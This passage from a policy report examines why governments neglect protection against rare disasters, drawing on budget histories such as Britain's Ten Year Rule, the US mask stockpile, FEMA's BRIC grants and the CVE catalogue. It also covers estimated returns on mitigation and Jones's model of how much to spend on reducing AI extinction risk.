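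Fishman and Klunover also find that more sophisticated voters can make the problem worse. If voters infer an incumbent's competence from a decision, a well-informed incumbent copies an uninformed one. Either both always act or both never act, regardless of the actual danger.

### What legislators believe about voters

Politicians may also neglect protection because they misread the public. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) ran a national survey experiment on US state legislators and members of the public. They told members of the public what their state spent on preparedness and relief, what the average state spent, and how much damage past disasters had done.

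The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that, on average, people wanted their state to spend about six times as much as it did on each. State legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. They also said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

The sixfold figure is less impressive than it sounds. Multiplying both budgets by six would leave the balance between them unchanged, and people who have just read about past damage may feel more generous than usual. It matters more that the public didn't favour relief, because legislators wrongly believed it did.

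The legislators' mistaken belief about what voters want and their lower responsiveness are separate problems. Polling could correct the belief, but a legislator who knows that voters want preparedness may still give their wishes less weight. Healy and Malhotra's county results suggest that this could make electoral sense.

In its summary of the study, the 2035 Initiative advises legislators to use voters' support for preparedness to improve their chances of re-election. The advice is reasonable if voters just haven't been hearing about preparedness.

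### Expected rescue

A government that expects someone else to pay for a disaster has less reason to prepare for it, even if it never faces an election. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. The rescuer would like to announce in advance that it won't help, so that others protect themselves, but everyone knows it will help once families have lost their homes.

The invented example of the $20 million protective capacity, which averts $60 million of damage in an average year, shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a province would have to pay for the capacity, while the national government pays for three-quarters of any disaster damage. The province would save only $15 million a year, so it would sensibly refuse to spend the $20 million, and the country as a whole would lose $40 million a year. The province would have the same reason to refuse whenever the national government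 covers more than two-thirds of the damage.

Australia's federal government helps states pay for disaster recovery through four categories of payment, two of which are at the prime minister's discretion. No prime minister has ever refused a discretionary payment, according to *Budgeting for Natural Disasters* (Phillips, Smith and Debelle, 2025). More broadly, governments often come under pressure to pay more for disasters than they had promised, according to *Managing Disaster-Related Contingent Liabilities* (Gamper, Signer and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper by OECD and World Bank staff.

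These sources show that the rescue is predictable, but not how much protection states give up because of it. Fishman and Klunover cite a theoretical model by Cohen and Werker in which international aid makes governments more likely to underinvest in disaster policy, but a model can establish only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The effect is also limited because recovery payments can't undo deaths, and a premier whose voters drowned faces consequences beyond the cost of repairs.

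Refusing to pay for relief would be cruel, and a threat to refuse would be hard to believe. A better remedy is for the rescuer to pay the same share of the cost of protection as it pays of the damage. In the example, the national government would pay $15 million towards the capacity. The province would then pay $5 million to save itself $15 million, so it would have good reason to agree.

### Yearly budget rounds

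When officials set a yearly budget, they compare the certain cost of a protective programme with a loss that may not happen. They could compare the cost with the average loss, as an insurer would. But some governments leave future disasters out of their forecasts, so their accounts do not include the benefit of protection.

According to Phillips and colleagues, Australia's federal budget projects spending over four years but includes recovery costs only for disasters that have already happened. The Treasury says it can't quantify the cost of future disasters because they are unpredictable. Over ten budgets, the government set aside an average of A$215 million for the coming year and spent about A$1.6 billion. In 2021–22 it budgeted A$327 million and spent A$5.84 billion.

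That one year accounts for more than a third of the decade's spending. Without it, the average would be about A$1.1 billion, still five times the amount budgeted, so one bad year doesn't explain the shortfall.

Leaving expected disaster losses out of budgets puts protection at a disadvantage. Australia's budget rules require ministers to include offsetting savings in new spending proposals before cabinet considers them. A minister proposing a programme to reduce the cost of future floods can't count that reduction as a saving, because the budget doesn't include the cost of future floods. In the invented example, the capacity would appear as an $80 million cost over four years. If the accounts included expected disaster losses, and the government bore all of them, the capacity would appear as a net saving of $160 million.

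Phillips and colleagues therefore want the government to include expected disaster costs in the budget. They point out that the Treasury already forecasts welfare spending, although it underestimated two large programmes by A$3.4 billion in 2023–24. The comparison slightly favours their argument, because disaster costs vary far more from year to year. A forecast of A$1.6 billion for 2021–22 would have been A$4.2 billion too low, but still much closer than the actual forecast.

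This remedy is politically difficult because including the expected costs would make the government's forecast balance about A$6 billion worse over four years, even though its actual spending wouldn't change. It is also incomplete, since a budget counts only the government's own costs. If the government bore a third of the damage in the example, the capacity would only just pay for itself in the accounts, and the accounts wouldn't include the lives it saved.

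It is unclear whether such reforms lead to more protection. In *Budgeting for disasters*, Phaup and Kirschner (2010) found that many countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted policies consistent with recognising the costs of disasters before they happen. The two researchers had too little information to say how effective those policies were.

Officials may also underestimate the average loss. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that when people poorly understand a risk, good experiences can lead them to underestimate it and invest too little, even if they reason carefully. This can happen without elections or a faulty budget process, and it could affect a company as easily as a ministry.

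A severe disaster can also use up the money for preventing the next one. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, model a disaster as raising public concern but also destroying output and creating rebuilding costs. If those costs affect policy more than the concern does, climate policy weakens even though people are more worried. They illustrate this with the storms of 1990, when Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had an exceptional number of disasters by their own standards. Over the next decade, those countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other western European countries did.

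Galanis and colleagues rightly call this an illustration rather than a test, because it covers only 16 countries. Laws to limit climate change are also a poor stand-in for flood defences. Galanis and colleagues cite a study of 15 local cases, which found that when policy did change after extreme weather, it usually moved towards managing risk and adapting, which is much closer to protective capacity.

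### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations predict too little protection, so a low budget isn't evidence for one over another. They differ on where neglect would be worst and what would reduce it.

| Explanation | Where neglect should be worst | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility effect | Where results reveal little about the government's competence | Realistic exercises and independent tests, with published results |
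| Suspicion of motives | Where officials can profit from the spending | Detailed spending plans fixed in advance, and outside audits |
| Fear of false alarms | Where voters can later see that the danger wasn't real | Judging officials on what they knew at the time |
| Legislators' mistaken beliefs | Where politicians think voters prefer relief | Showing politicians good polling |
| Expected rescue | In lower levels of government with generous outside help | Sharing the cost of protection as well as the damage |
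| Yearly budget rounds | Where forecasts leave out future disasters | Including expected losses in the budget |

Expected rescue can't easily explain why US federal spending shifted from preparedness towards relief, since no higher government could rescue Washington. It better explains neglect by states and counties. The budget explanation should apply even to a government that never holds elections, while the visibility effect and suspicion of motives depend on officials who want to be re-elected.

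A particularly useful test would be to tell voters in randomly chosen districts how much their representative had spent on protection. The representative should gain votes if voters had merely been uninformed, but lose votes if they suspected the representative's motives. In Mani and Mukand's basic model, the news should not help the representative. Voters in the model reward competence, and once they know the spending, they can subtract its effect exactly from the results they see. Better evidence of competence would help, such as a drill in which the sirens worked and residents reached high ground in time.

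The imaginary-governor experiment is the closest to this test so far. Its results favour the idea that voters are uninformed, but it involved no real politicians.

Any explanation also has to account for governments that do prepare. *Shocks and Politics* (Bussell 2025) argues that preparedness occurs where ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. Most of the theories above leave out capability and assume that a government could protect people if it chose to. A poor country without trained forecasters may neglect flood warning even though its voters want it, its politicians know this and its budget includes every expected loss, and none of the remedies in the table would provide the forecasters.

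## What happens to protective budgets in the years between crises?

If those explanations are right, protective budgets should shrink when a danger seems remote. The history of particular budgets shows more clearly than a model how fast the money goes and whether it returns. British defence between the wars, the US stock of medical masks, a US grant programme for disaster mitigation and the public catalogue of software flaws all lost funding, or nearly did, when no crisis was under way. These cases aren't a random sample, because historians and reporters took an interest in them after something went wrong or almost did, and nobody keeps a list of the stockpiles that governments cut and never turned out to need.

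### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, nine months after the First World War armistice, the British cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. This Ten Year Rule may have been a sensible assumption, but *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009) explains that its purpose was to help the chancellor of the exchequer win the cuts he needed to balance his budget.

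The assumption of ten years of peace, as first written, would have run out in 1929. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, secured a decision to restart the ten years each day until the government cancelled the rule. An official planning in 1928 therefore assumed peace until 1938, and one planning in 1931 assumed peace until 1941. Because the end date never got closer, the case for buying ships and guns did not grow stronger each year, as it would have with a fixed date. The services in effect had to get rid of the rule before they could win the argument about money. The cabinet cancelled it in 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai and the chiefs of staff had complained of serious deficiencies in all three services.

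The rule's effect on spending is less clear than its reputation suggests. Army spending fell from £974 million in 1918–19 to £95.1 million in 1921–22 and about £45 million the year after, but much of this was demobilisation, which would have happened without the rule. A forecast the chancellor produced in autumn 1919 provides a better test. It assumed no preparations for a major war before 1929 and put the cost of all three services at £135 million in a normal year. The budget for 1920–21 was £230.4 million, 71% higher than that.

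In 1934–35, two years after the cabinet dropped the rule, the services spent £113.9 million, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. That bought more than the forecast £135 million would have bought in 1919, because consumer prices had fallen by roughly a third since then.

Historians long treated the Ten-Year Rule as the basis of Treasury control over the services for the whole period. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, places the Treasury's victory in the mid-1920s, and his research suggests that the rule had little effect on the services' plans before 1924. Historians disagree less about the years from 1926 to 1932, when the Treasury did use the rule to hold spending down, although its effect may have been modest even in the late 1920s. Peden warns that hindsight makes it easy to judge the policies of the 1920s unfairly.

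The warning is fair, because the assumption that Britain would not fight a great war for ten years was correct for its first decade. Britain entered a great war in September 1939, so a planner who expected ten years of peace in 1925 was right. The assumption became false in September 1929 but stayed in force for another two and a half years.

Rebuilding probably took longer than that. Gibbs's official history of the period, *Grand Strategy*, dates the first report on the services' deficiencies to the winter of 1933–34, and the government adopted its first full rearmament programme only around the start of 1936. By 1938–39 defence spending had reached £382.5 million, or 7.7% of national income, up from 2.8% four years earlier. Engelsberg Ideas calls this the largest peacetime increase in British economic history. The money came back before the crisis, once the danger was visible. But Gibbs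 lists production and labour alongside finance among the limits on rearmament in those years, and a Treasury can't fix a shortage of skilled workers as quickly as it can approve a budget.

Gibbs also argues that appeasement reflected a national attitude, and that Stanley Baldwin and Neville Chamberlain, prime ministers in the 1930s, didn't dupe or bully the country into it. If he is right, voters and ministers seem to have wanted much the same thing, so interwar Britain is a poor example of politicians withholding protection that voters wanted.

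### Masks after the 2009 pandemic

The US government keeps medicines and medical equipment in the warehouses of the Strategic National Stockpile, including N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, its managers sent out 85 million of these masks, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Congress had paid for this equipment with emergency money rather than through the stockpile's ordinary budget.

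The manufacturers' trade group, which had an obvious interest in new orders, urged the government to restock immediately. Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports that a federally backed task force gave the same advice. The government didn't follow it. When Covid-19 reached the United States in early 2020, the stockpile held about 13 million N95s, according to Fortune (2020). The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March and didn't expect large deliveries until the end of April.

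Managers of the Strategic National Stockpile had about $600 million a year to spend and put lifesaving drugs and equipment first, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports that planners recommended spending scarce money on things only a government would buy, such as smallpox vaccine, which nobody sells to the public. Hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers.

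This makes sense for an earthquake, when suppliers elsewhere have masks to spare. In a pandemic, every hospital wants masks in the same week, and the foreign factories that make them also have customers at home. Official reviews after H1N1 and the 2014 Ebola outbreak had already stressed the need for domestic manufacturing. In August 2019, a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion showed that factories could not meet demand in a flu pandemic. Officials circulated the report on the exercise in January 2020, the month the first American cases of Covid-19 appeared.

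Restocking wouldn't have prevented the shortage. The health department estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks a year. At that rate, 85 million masks would have lasted about nine days, and 13 million less than a day and a half. But restocking would have been cheap. If a mask costs a dollar and keeps for five years, holding 85 million costs $17 million a year, or about 3% of the stockpile's budget, plus storage. The managers had many other items that needed about as much money, so this doesn't prove they chose badly, but it suggests lack of money was only part of the problem.

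According to the audit, the stockpile's budget stayed roughly flat after 2002, rose slightly between 2008 and 2010, and fell overall from 2010 to 2017, while Congress and the health department kept adding duties. The stockpile took on antiviral drugs in 2003, mobile hospital units in 2004 and hurricane supplies in 2005. From 2006, another office in the department could buy new drugs and vaccines for the stockpile under a separate programme, but the stockpile then had to pay from its own budget to store them and replace them when they expired.

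The stockpile was also part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency, until 2018. Its officials told the auditors that they couldn't ask for more money without cutting or closing other CDC programmes. This is fairly direct evidence of a reserve losing out to work that produces results every year, although it comes from the people who wanted the money.

Some of the neglect had causes other than money. A reorganisation stopped the committee that advised on what to buy from meeting from 2018 to 2020, so managers were working from a review of the 2016 stock.

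Governments spend heavily on an outbreak, lose interest when it ends, and start the next one unprepared. An international working group convened by the World Bank named this pattern in the title of its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. The US supply of masks followed both parts of the pattern. After Covid-19 arrived, the government put $8.8 billion of supplemental money into the Strategic National Stockpile, according to HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*. By late November 2020 the stockpile held some 142 million N95s, as WHYY's *A revamped Strategic National Stockpile still can’t match the pandemic’s latest surge* reported, about eleven times the number it had at the start of the year.

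The second round of neglect has been uneven so far. Congress gave the stockpile about $980 million for fiscal 2024, roughly 30% more than before the pandemic when adjusted for inflation, and the stopgap law in force in December 2026 holds most federal programmes at the previous year's level. Vaccine development fared worse. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers had produced fastest against Covid-19. The department said it did so because these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists dispute. Since that dispute is about whether the protection works, forgetting the last pandemic doesn't explain the decision.

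### A grant programme for disaster mitigation

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, launched Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) during Donald Trump's first term. The programme pays states and local governments for projects that reduce damage from future disasters, and it became the agency's largest such programme. Its money came partly from a 2021 infrastructure law and partly from sums set aside from the Disaster Relief Fund, which also pays for aid after disasters.

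In April 2025 FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, ended the BRIC disaster grant program. He called it "wasteful and ineffective", according to FEDagent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program after Federal Court Order*. The agency cancelled that year's round of applications, which ASFPM's *FEMA Ordered to Restart BRIC Program* estimates was worth about $750 million, and stopped making awards to projects it had already selected. By the end of June it had also reversed the set-aside of more than $4 billion.

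A group of states sued. In August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, temporarily barred FEMA from using the money for anything else, and the agency put it back. On 11 December he ruled that ending the programme was unlawful (Stearns, 2025, *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*). FEMA had argued that it had made no final decision. Stearns noted that nearly 700 selected projects were waiting, and that in the seven months since the announcement FEMA had sent six requests for information about them and funded none of them.

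The judge ruled for the states on three grounds. First, a law bars the government from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without authorization from Congress, and mitigation is one of those functions. Second, the spending law for 2024 forbade moving money within an appropriation to increase or decrease grant programmes, and FEMA apparently meant to shift BRIC's money to grants for relief after disasters. Third, other laws guaranteed each state a minimum amount every year and required FEMA to offer $200 million a year from the infrastructure law, and FEMA had done neither for 2024 or 2025.

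Accounts differ on how much FEMA had cancelled. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists all awards from 2020 to 2023 as lost, but Judge Stearns found that the agency hadn't formally terminated any grant it had already awarded. The court's finding is more reliable because both sides could contest it. The stalled projects were mainly those FEMA had chosen but not yet signed.

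Winning the case didn't restart the programme, so the states went back to court in February 2026. On 6 March, Stearns gave FEMA 21 days to open a new round. Two days before the deadline, the agency said it would fund up to $1 billion of projects (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit*, 2026). Applications closed on 23 July. Towns that applied may see little money before 2027, because a selected project can wait months or years for permits before FEMA signs a grant.

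The plan to move mitigation money into relief looks like the shift that Healy and Malhotra traced in federal spending, compressed into a few weeks, though nothing in the case shows that officials were seeking votes. The court also did not consider whether BRIC was good value. If Hamilton was right about the waste, closing the programme could have been sound policy carried out unlawfully. The case shows how quickly an agency can drop a protective programme when it can stop signing grants without a vote in Congress. FEMA stopped within days, and the states needed almost a year to get a new round of applications opened.

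### The catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier, so a software company, a hospital and a government can tell they are discussing the same bug. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has helped run the programme since 1999. The programme's only federal sponsor is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

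In mid-April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract was about to expire without a renewal. The website would stay up, but no new flaws would go into the catalogue after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). MITRE expected security advisories, commercial tools and emergency response to deteriorate as a result. Within hours, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. The expired contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

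CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff at the time, so many saw the lapse as another cut. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that a CISA official later blamed a broad internal review of contracts for a brief delay, and said operations had continued without disruption. The catalogue nearly stopped because its funding depended on a single signature at one agency, and on either account there is no sign that anybody had compared its benefits with its cost and judged it not worth funding.

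CVE is also an unusual case of hidden benefits, because most voters have never heard of it but security teams use it every working day. Those teams complained at once, which probably helps explain why CVE got its money back within hours, while the towns waiting for BRIC grants needed a judge to intervene.

The funding arrangement has improved since then. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member, said he understood that the catalogue used to compete for whatever was left over in CISA's budget and now has a higher priority. Outsiders can't tell how much better the new arrangement is, because the sum is secret and MITRE has refused to show the contract even to the board.

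CISA could presumably withdraw what it has promised. Two House Democrats proposed an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would have written the programme into law, but in July 2026 the House Rules Committee blocked a vote on the amendment. A CISA official welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could stop the programme from adapting. Even if Congress had passed the amendment, the authorisation would not have provided any money by itself.

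A protected budget can also fail to keep up with the work it funds, as the stockpile's did. The catalogue had published more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September 2026 and was heading for 96,000 by the end of the year, largely because researchers are using AI to find them, according to ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). CISA is therefore shifting its attention from adding records to improving them. More than 530 outside organisations can assign identifiers, which spreads some of the load, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency has begun supervising European ones. Their work partly substitutes for federal money, whereas masks and flood defences have no such substitute.

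### Spending that rose and stayed up

The mask stockpile's budget shows that governments don't always forget a crisis. It was steady at $51 million a year until 2001. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress gave the stockpile a new mission and far more money. Two decades later it was still getting about $600 million a year, nearly twelve times as much, although no large biological attack on the United States had occurred in that time. Its managers bought anthrax drugs and smallpox vaccine throughout this period, even though they couldn't find money for masks.

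Federal security spending as a whole behaved similarly. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, estimated in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that a decade after the attacks, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before them. They asked how many attacks this extra spending would have to deal with each year to be worth its cost. They assumed that it reduced the risk by 45%, on top of what existing measures already achieved. If each attack would do damage *L*, the number of attacks a year that would otherwise succeed must be at least

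$$N = \frac{\$75\text{ billion}}{0.45 \times L}$$

The answer depends almost entirely on the attack one has in mind:

| Damage from one attack | Attacks a year needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|
| $100 million (a car bomb in a busy street) | 1,667 |
| $1 billion | 167 |
| $200 billion (roughly the scale of September 2001) | 0.83 |
| $5 trillion (an invented worst case) | 0.03, or one every 30 years |

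Mueller and Stewart emphasized the first figure, more than four attacks every day, and concluded that much of the spending was excessive. A defender of the spending would point to the last row, which is not from Mueller and Stewart. A real chance of a nuclear bomb in a city might justify the money even if the spending never stopped a car bomb. But the 45% would then have to apply specifically to nuclear plots, and it is hard to see how airport screening or grants to rural police departments could achieve that.

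Quiet years also don't prove that the spending worked, although the preparedness paradox can be used to defend a budget this way. They are no better as evidence than the quiet New Year's Day that supposedly proved the Y2K bug was a hoax. Some plots fail because of security, but nobody can count the plotters who never start.

Judging individual measures works better than judging total spending. In an earlier study of aviation, Stewart and Mueller estimated that strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while putting armed marshals on flights cost about $180 million. By the standards US agencies normally apply to safety rules, the doors were well worth the money and the marshals were far from it. Congress funded both during the same period of alarm, and the marshal program continued.

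One explanation comes from Fishman and Klunover's model, in which officials act against even remote dangers when voters never find out whether the measures were necessary. Counterterrorism nearly meets that condition, because the evidence is usually secret and there is none for a plot that was deterred before it began. An official who cut the air marshals would save money that few voters would notice and would be blamed for the next hijacking. But a stock of masks is just as hard to judge in a year without a pandemic, and nobody feared cutting it. The difference may be that people expect a government to stop terrorism but see a pandemic as something that happens to it.

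### Year-2000 repairs as a case of excess

Critics often put the hundreds of billions spent on the Y2K bug in the same category as the marshals. Some of the repairs were plainly necessary, so the dispute is about which faults were worth repairing in advance. A business could instead have waited for a program to fail and fixed it then. The video shop with the century of late fees only had to apologize, but a failure at a nuclear plant or a payments network could have done great damage. If thousands of firms had discovered their faults on the same morning, they would also have been competing for the same programmers.

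On that reasoning, some of the spending was certainly wasted, because firms repaired trivial systems along with vital ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for the wasted share. But the excess was at least temporary, because the danger had a date and firms had no reason to keep the repair teams after it passed. Terrorism has no such date, so officials can never declare the job finished.

### What decides whether the money lasts

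The severity of a crisis affects later protective budgets less than one might expect. The attacks of September 2001 changed the stockpile's budget for twenty years. The H1N1 pandemic barely changed it, though it killed about 12,500 Americans, roughly four times as many as the attacks.

How Congress provided the money seems to matter more. After 2001 it raised the stockpile's regular annual budget and gave the health department a standing legal duty to maintain the stock. Officials ordinarily start from last year's figure when they set a budget, so the higher level persisted. Congress funded masks through one-off emergency laws. Once the masks were gone, the annual budget had no line for replacing them, and managers would have had to take the money from something else. The $8.8 billion in 2020 was also one-off money, and many of the masks it bought will have expired by now.

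Protection that works well may, perversely, be less likely to get more money afterward. The stockpile performed well in 2009. Greg Burel, who ran it at the time, told PBS's *Depleted National Stockpile Contributed to COVID PPE Shortage* that the equipment was in place ahead of much of the disease. No scandal followed, and Congress didn't rebuild the stock. There were obvious failures in 2001 and 2020, and the regular budget rose after each. This fits the preparedness paradox, but three crises at one stockpile are thin evidence. H1N1 also turned out milder than experts had feared, which gave everyone a better reason to relax.

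A lasting budget increase can still be a waste of money. Spending on both cockpit doors and air marshals lasted, but only the doors were worth it. Overspending seems most likely where officials are blamed for a failure but don't pay to prevent it, and where nobody has to show what the latest increase achieved. Those conditions are common just after a disaster, but they also hold for any agency that can keep its evidence secret, however long ago the disaster was.

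The two cuts of 2025 don't fit a simple story of fading memory either. FEMA ended BRIC six months after Hurricane Helene devastated western North Carolina, and the CVE contract ran out while software attacks were in the news every week. Both happened under an administration that was cutting federal programmes generally, so they are closer to one episode than to two independent cases. In BRIC's case, a legal restriction survived from an earlier crisis. Congress passed the ban on reducing FEMA's functions in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, and the states used it to win in court nineteen years later.

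## How much is it worth paying to avert a harm that may never come?

The lawsuit that revived the BRIC grants did not settle whether they were good value. That depends on how much harm the money prevents. For floods and storms, researchers can estimate this by comparing places that received more protection with places that received less. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to multiply guesses together, and their answers for how much it is worth paying to prevent one range from nothing to most of the world's consumption.

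### Measured returns on disaster protection

Healy and Malhotra, who found that preparedness spending won presidents no votes, used the same county data to estimate how much damage it prevented. They compared property and crop damage in each county during one election cycle with federal preparedness spending there over the previous two cycles, using the same county and year effects as in their voting model. Where preparedness spending had been 1% higher, later damage was about 0.105% lower.

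Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% rise costs $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, and 0.105% of that is $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore averted

$$\frac{\$49.4\text{ million}}{\$6.7\text{ million}} \approx \$7.37$$

of damage in a single cycle.

A levee keeps working after the first four-year cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that protection wears out at 6% a year, and they discounted future savings at 4% a year because a dollar invested elsewhere would have earned a return. Together, these rates divide the benefit by about 1.47 every four years. The first cycle's $7.37 is worth $5.00 today, the second cycle's benefit is worth $3.39, and the third's is worth $2.30. The benefits from all future cycles add up to about $15.

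The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13. It may also be biased upward, because counties that have just had a disaster tend to receive more protection money, and their damage would have fallen anyway in the more ordinary years that followed. Adding controls for past damage and relief cut the estimated effect from 0.134% to 0.106%, and some of the bias may remain. But the figures leave out deaths and injuries, so the true benefit could be larger.

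Healy and Malhotra also separately examined spending meant to improve disaster response, such as firefighter training and contingency planning, and found no clear effect on damage (a coefficient of −0.030, with a standard error of 0.075). The $15 is therefore mainly a return on prevention, such as flood works. Training may still save lives, which a count of ruined houses and crops would not include.

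The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) gives a lower figure for similar spending. It covers 23 years of federal grants for work such as buying out flood-prone houses and strengthening buildings against earthquakes. The grants cost $27 billion and will eventually save about $160 billion, or $6 for every dollar spent. An earlier study put the return on FEMA's grants at $4 per dollar, according to FMLink's *Learn the value in terms of property costs and lives saved*.

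The gap between $6 and $15 widens when the two studies are compared on similar benefits. The institute's total includes $68 billion for injuries, deaths and post-traumatic stress, which Healy and Malhotra didn't count. Savings on property alone come to $58 billion, or about $2 for each dollar of cost. The studies cover different programmes, so their results needn't match, but a sevenfold difference on roughly the same kind of benefit shows how much the answer depends on the method.

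The $68 billion casualty figure, which covers about 600 deaths and a million non-fatal injuries, also depends on the dollar value assigned to each. At $10 million a life, the deaths account for only $6 billion, so most of the total depends on what the researchers thought an injury was worth.

The institute's highest return, $11 per dollar, is for adopting the latest building codes. The International Code Council, which writes model building codes, was one of the sponsors of earlier editions of the institute's full report, *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). That is a reason to want an independent estimate, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. Together, the studies make it likely that past protection repaid its cost, probably several times over.

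### What the next dollar would do

These ratios are averages, and money added to the budget would probably return less. Healy and Malhotra gave this warning about their own figure, because if officials fund the most urgent projects first, the best remaining project will return less than those already built.

The returns behind the institute's average vary in this way. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, grants against river floods saved about $7 per dollar spent, while earthquake grants cost $2.2 billion and saved $5.7 billion, a return the institute rounds to $3 per dollar. If an agency ran out of good flood projects and moved on to earthquakes, its next dollar would save less than half as much, even though its published average would hardly change.

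A rough calculation shows how fast the return could fall as spending rises. Suppose the relationship that Healy and Malhotra found, 0.105% less damage for 1% more spending, held at any budget. If the government doubled preparedness spending, the last dollar would avert about $7 of damage over its lifetime instead of $15. At ten times the budget, it would avert about $1.20. On these assumptions, the government could have spent several times as much and each added dollar would still have averted more than a dollar of damage. But a tenfold increase is far outside the data, and officials might not have found enough sound projects to fund.

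Estimates for work that hasn't been done yet are better evidence of what the next dollar would save. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that Americans could spend more than $500 billion on 15 kinds of home improvement and save more than $2 trillion. That is again an average, about $4 saved per dollar spent, across houses on flood plains and houses that barely need the work. It supports starting where the work would save the most per dollar, but not necessarily spending the whole sum.

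### Pricing a risk of death

To value protection against harms that have no damage record, economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to price small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies infer such figures mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs.

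The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes within two decades, spreading that sum over the period gives $5,000 per person a year, or 5–6% of GDP.

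Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. The comparison is only suggestive. Jones himself says that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Much of the loss also came from people staying at home to protect themselves, a different decision from paying taxes for somebody else's research.

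The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes, so Jones built a model in which people divide their income *y* between consumption and a sum *x* for reducing the danger. They choose *x* to maximise

$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

Here *u* is the wellbeing they get from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction after they have spent *x*, *V* is the value of the life that follows if they survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in chances of survival. Jones rearranges that condition into

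$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde V$$

where *s* is the share of income to spend, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and $\tilde V$ is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, $\tilde V$ is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

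For the full results, he needed to say how the risk falls as spending rises:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. *N* is the number of people paying, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones set α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

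| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

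With the baseline values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones picked and aren't real-world odds, because nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove.

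A more basic problem is that spending 15.8% of GDP a year would exceed the benefit. In his baseline case, Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years. People would be foolish to spend more than twice that to remove two-thirds of that risk.

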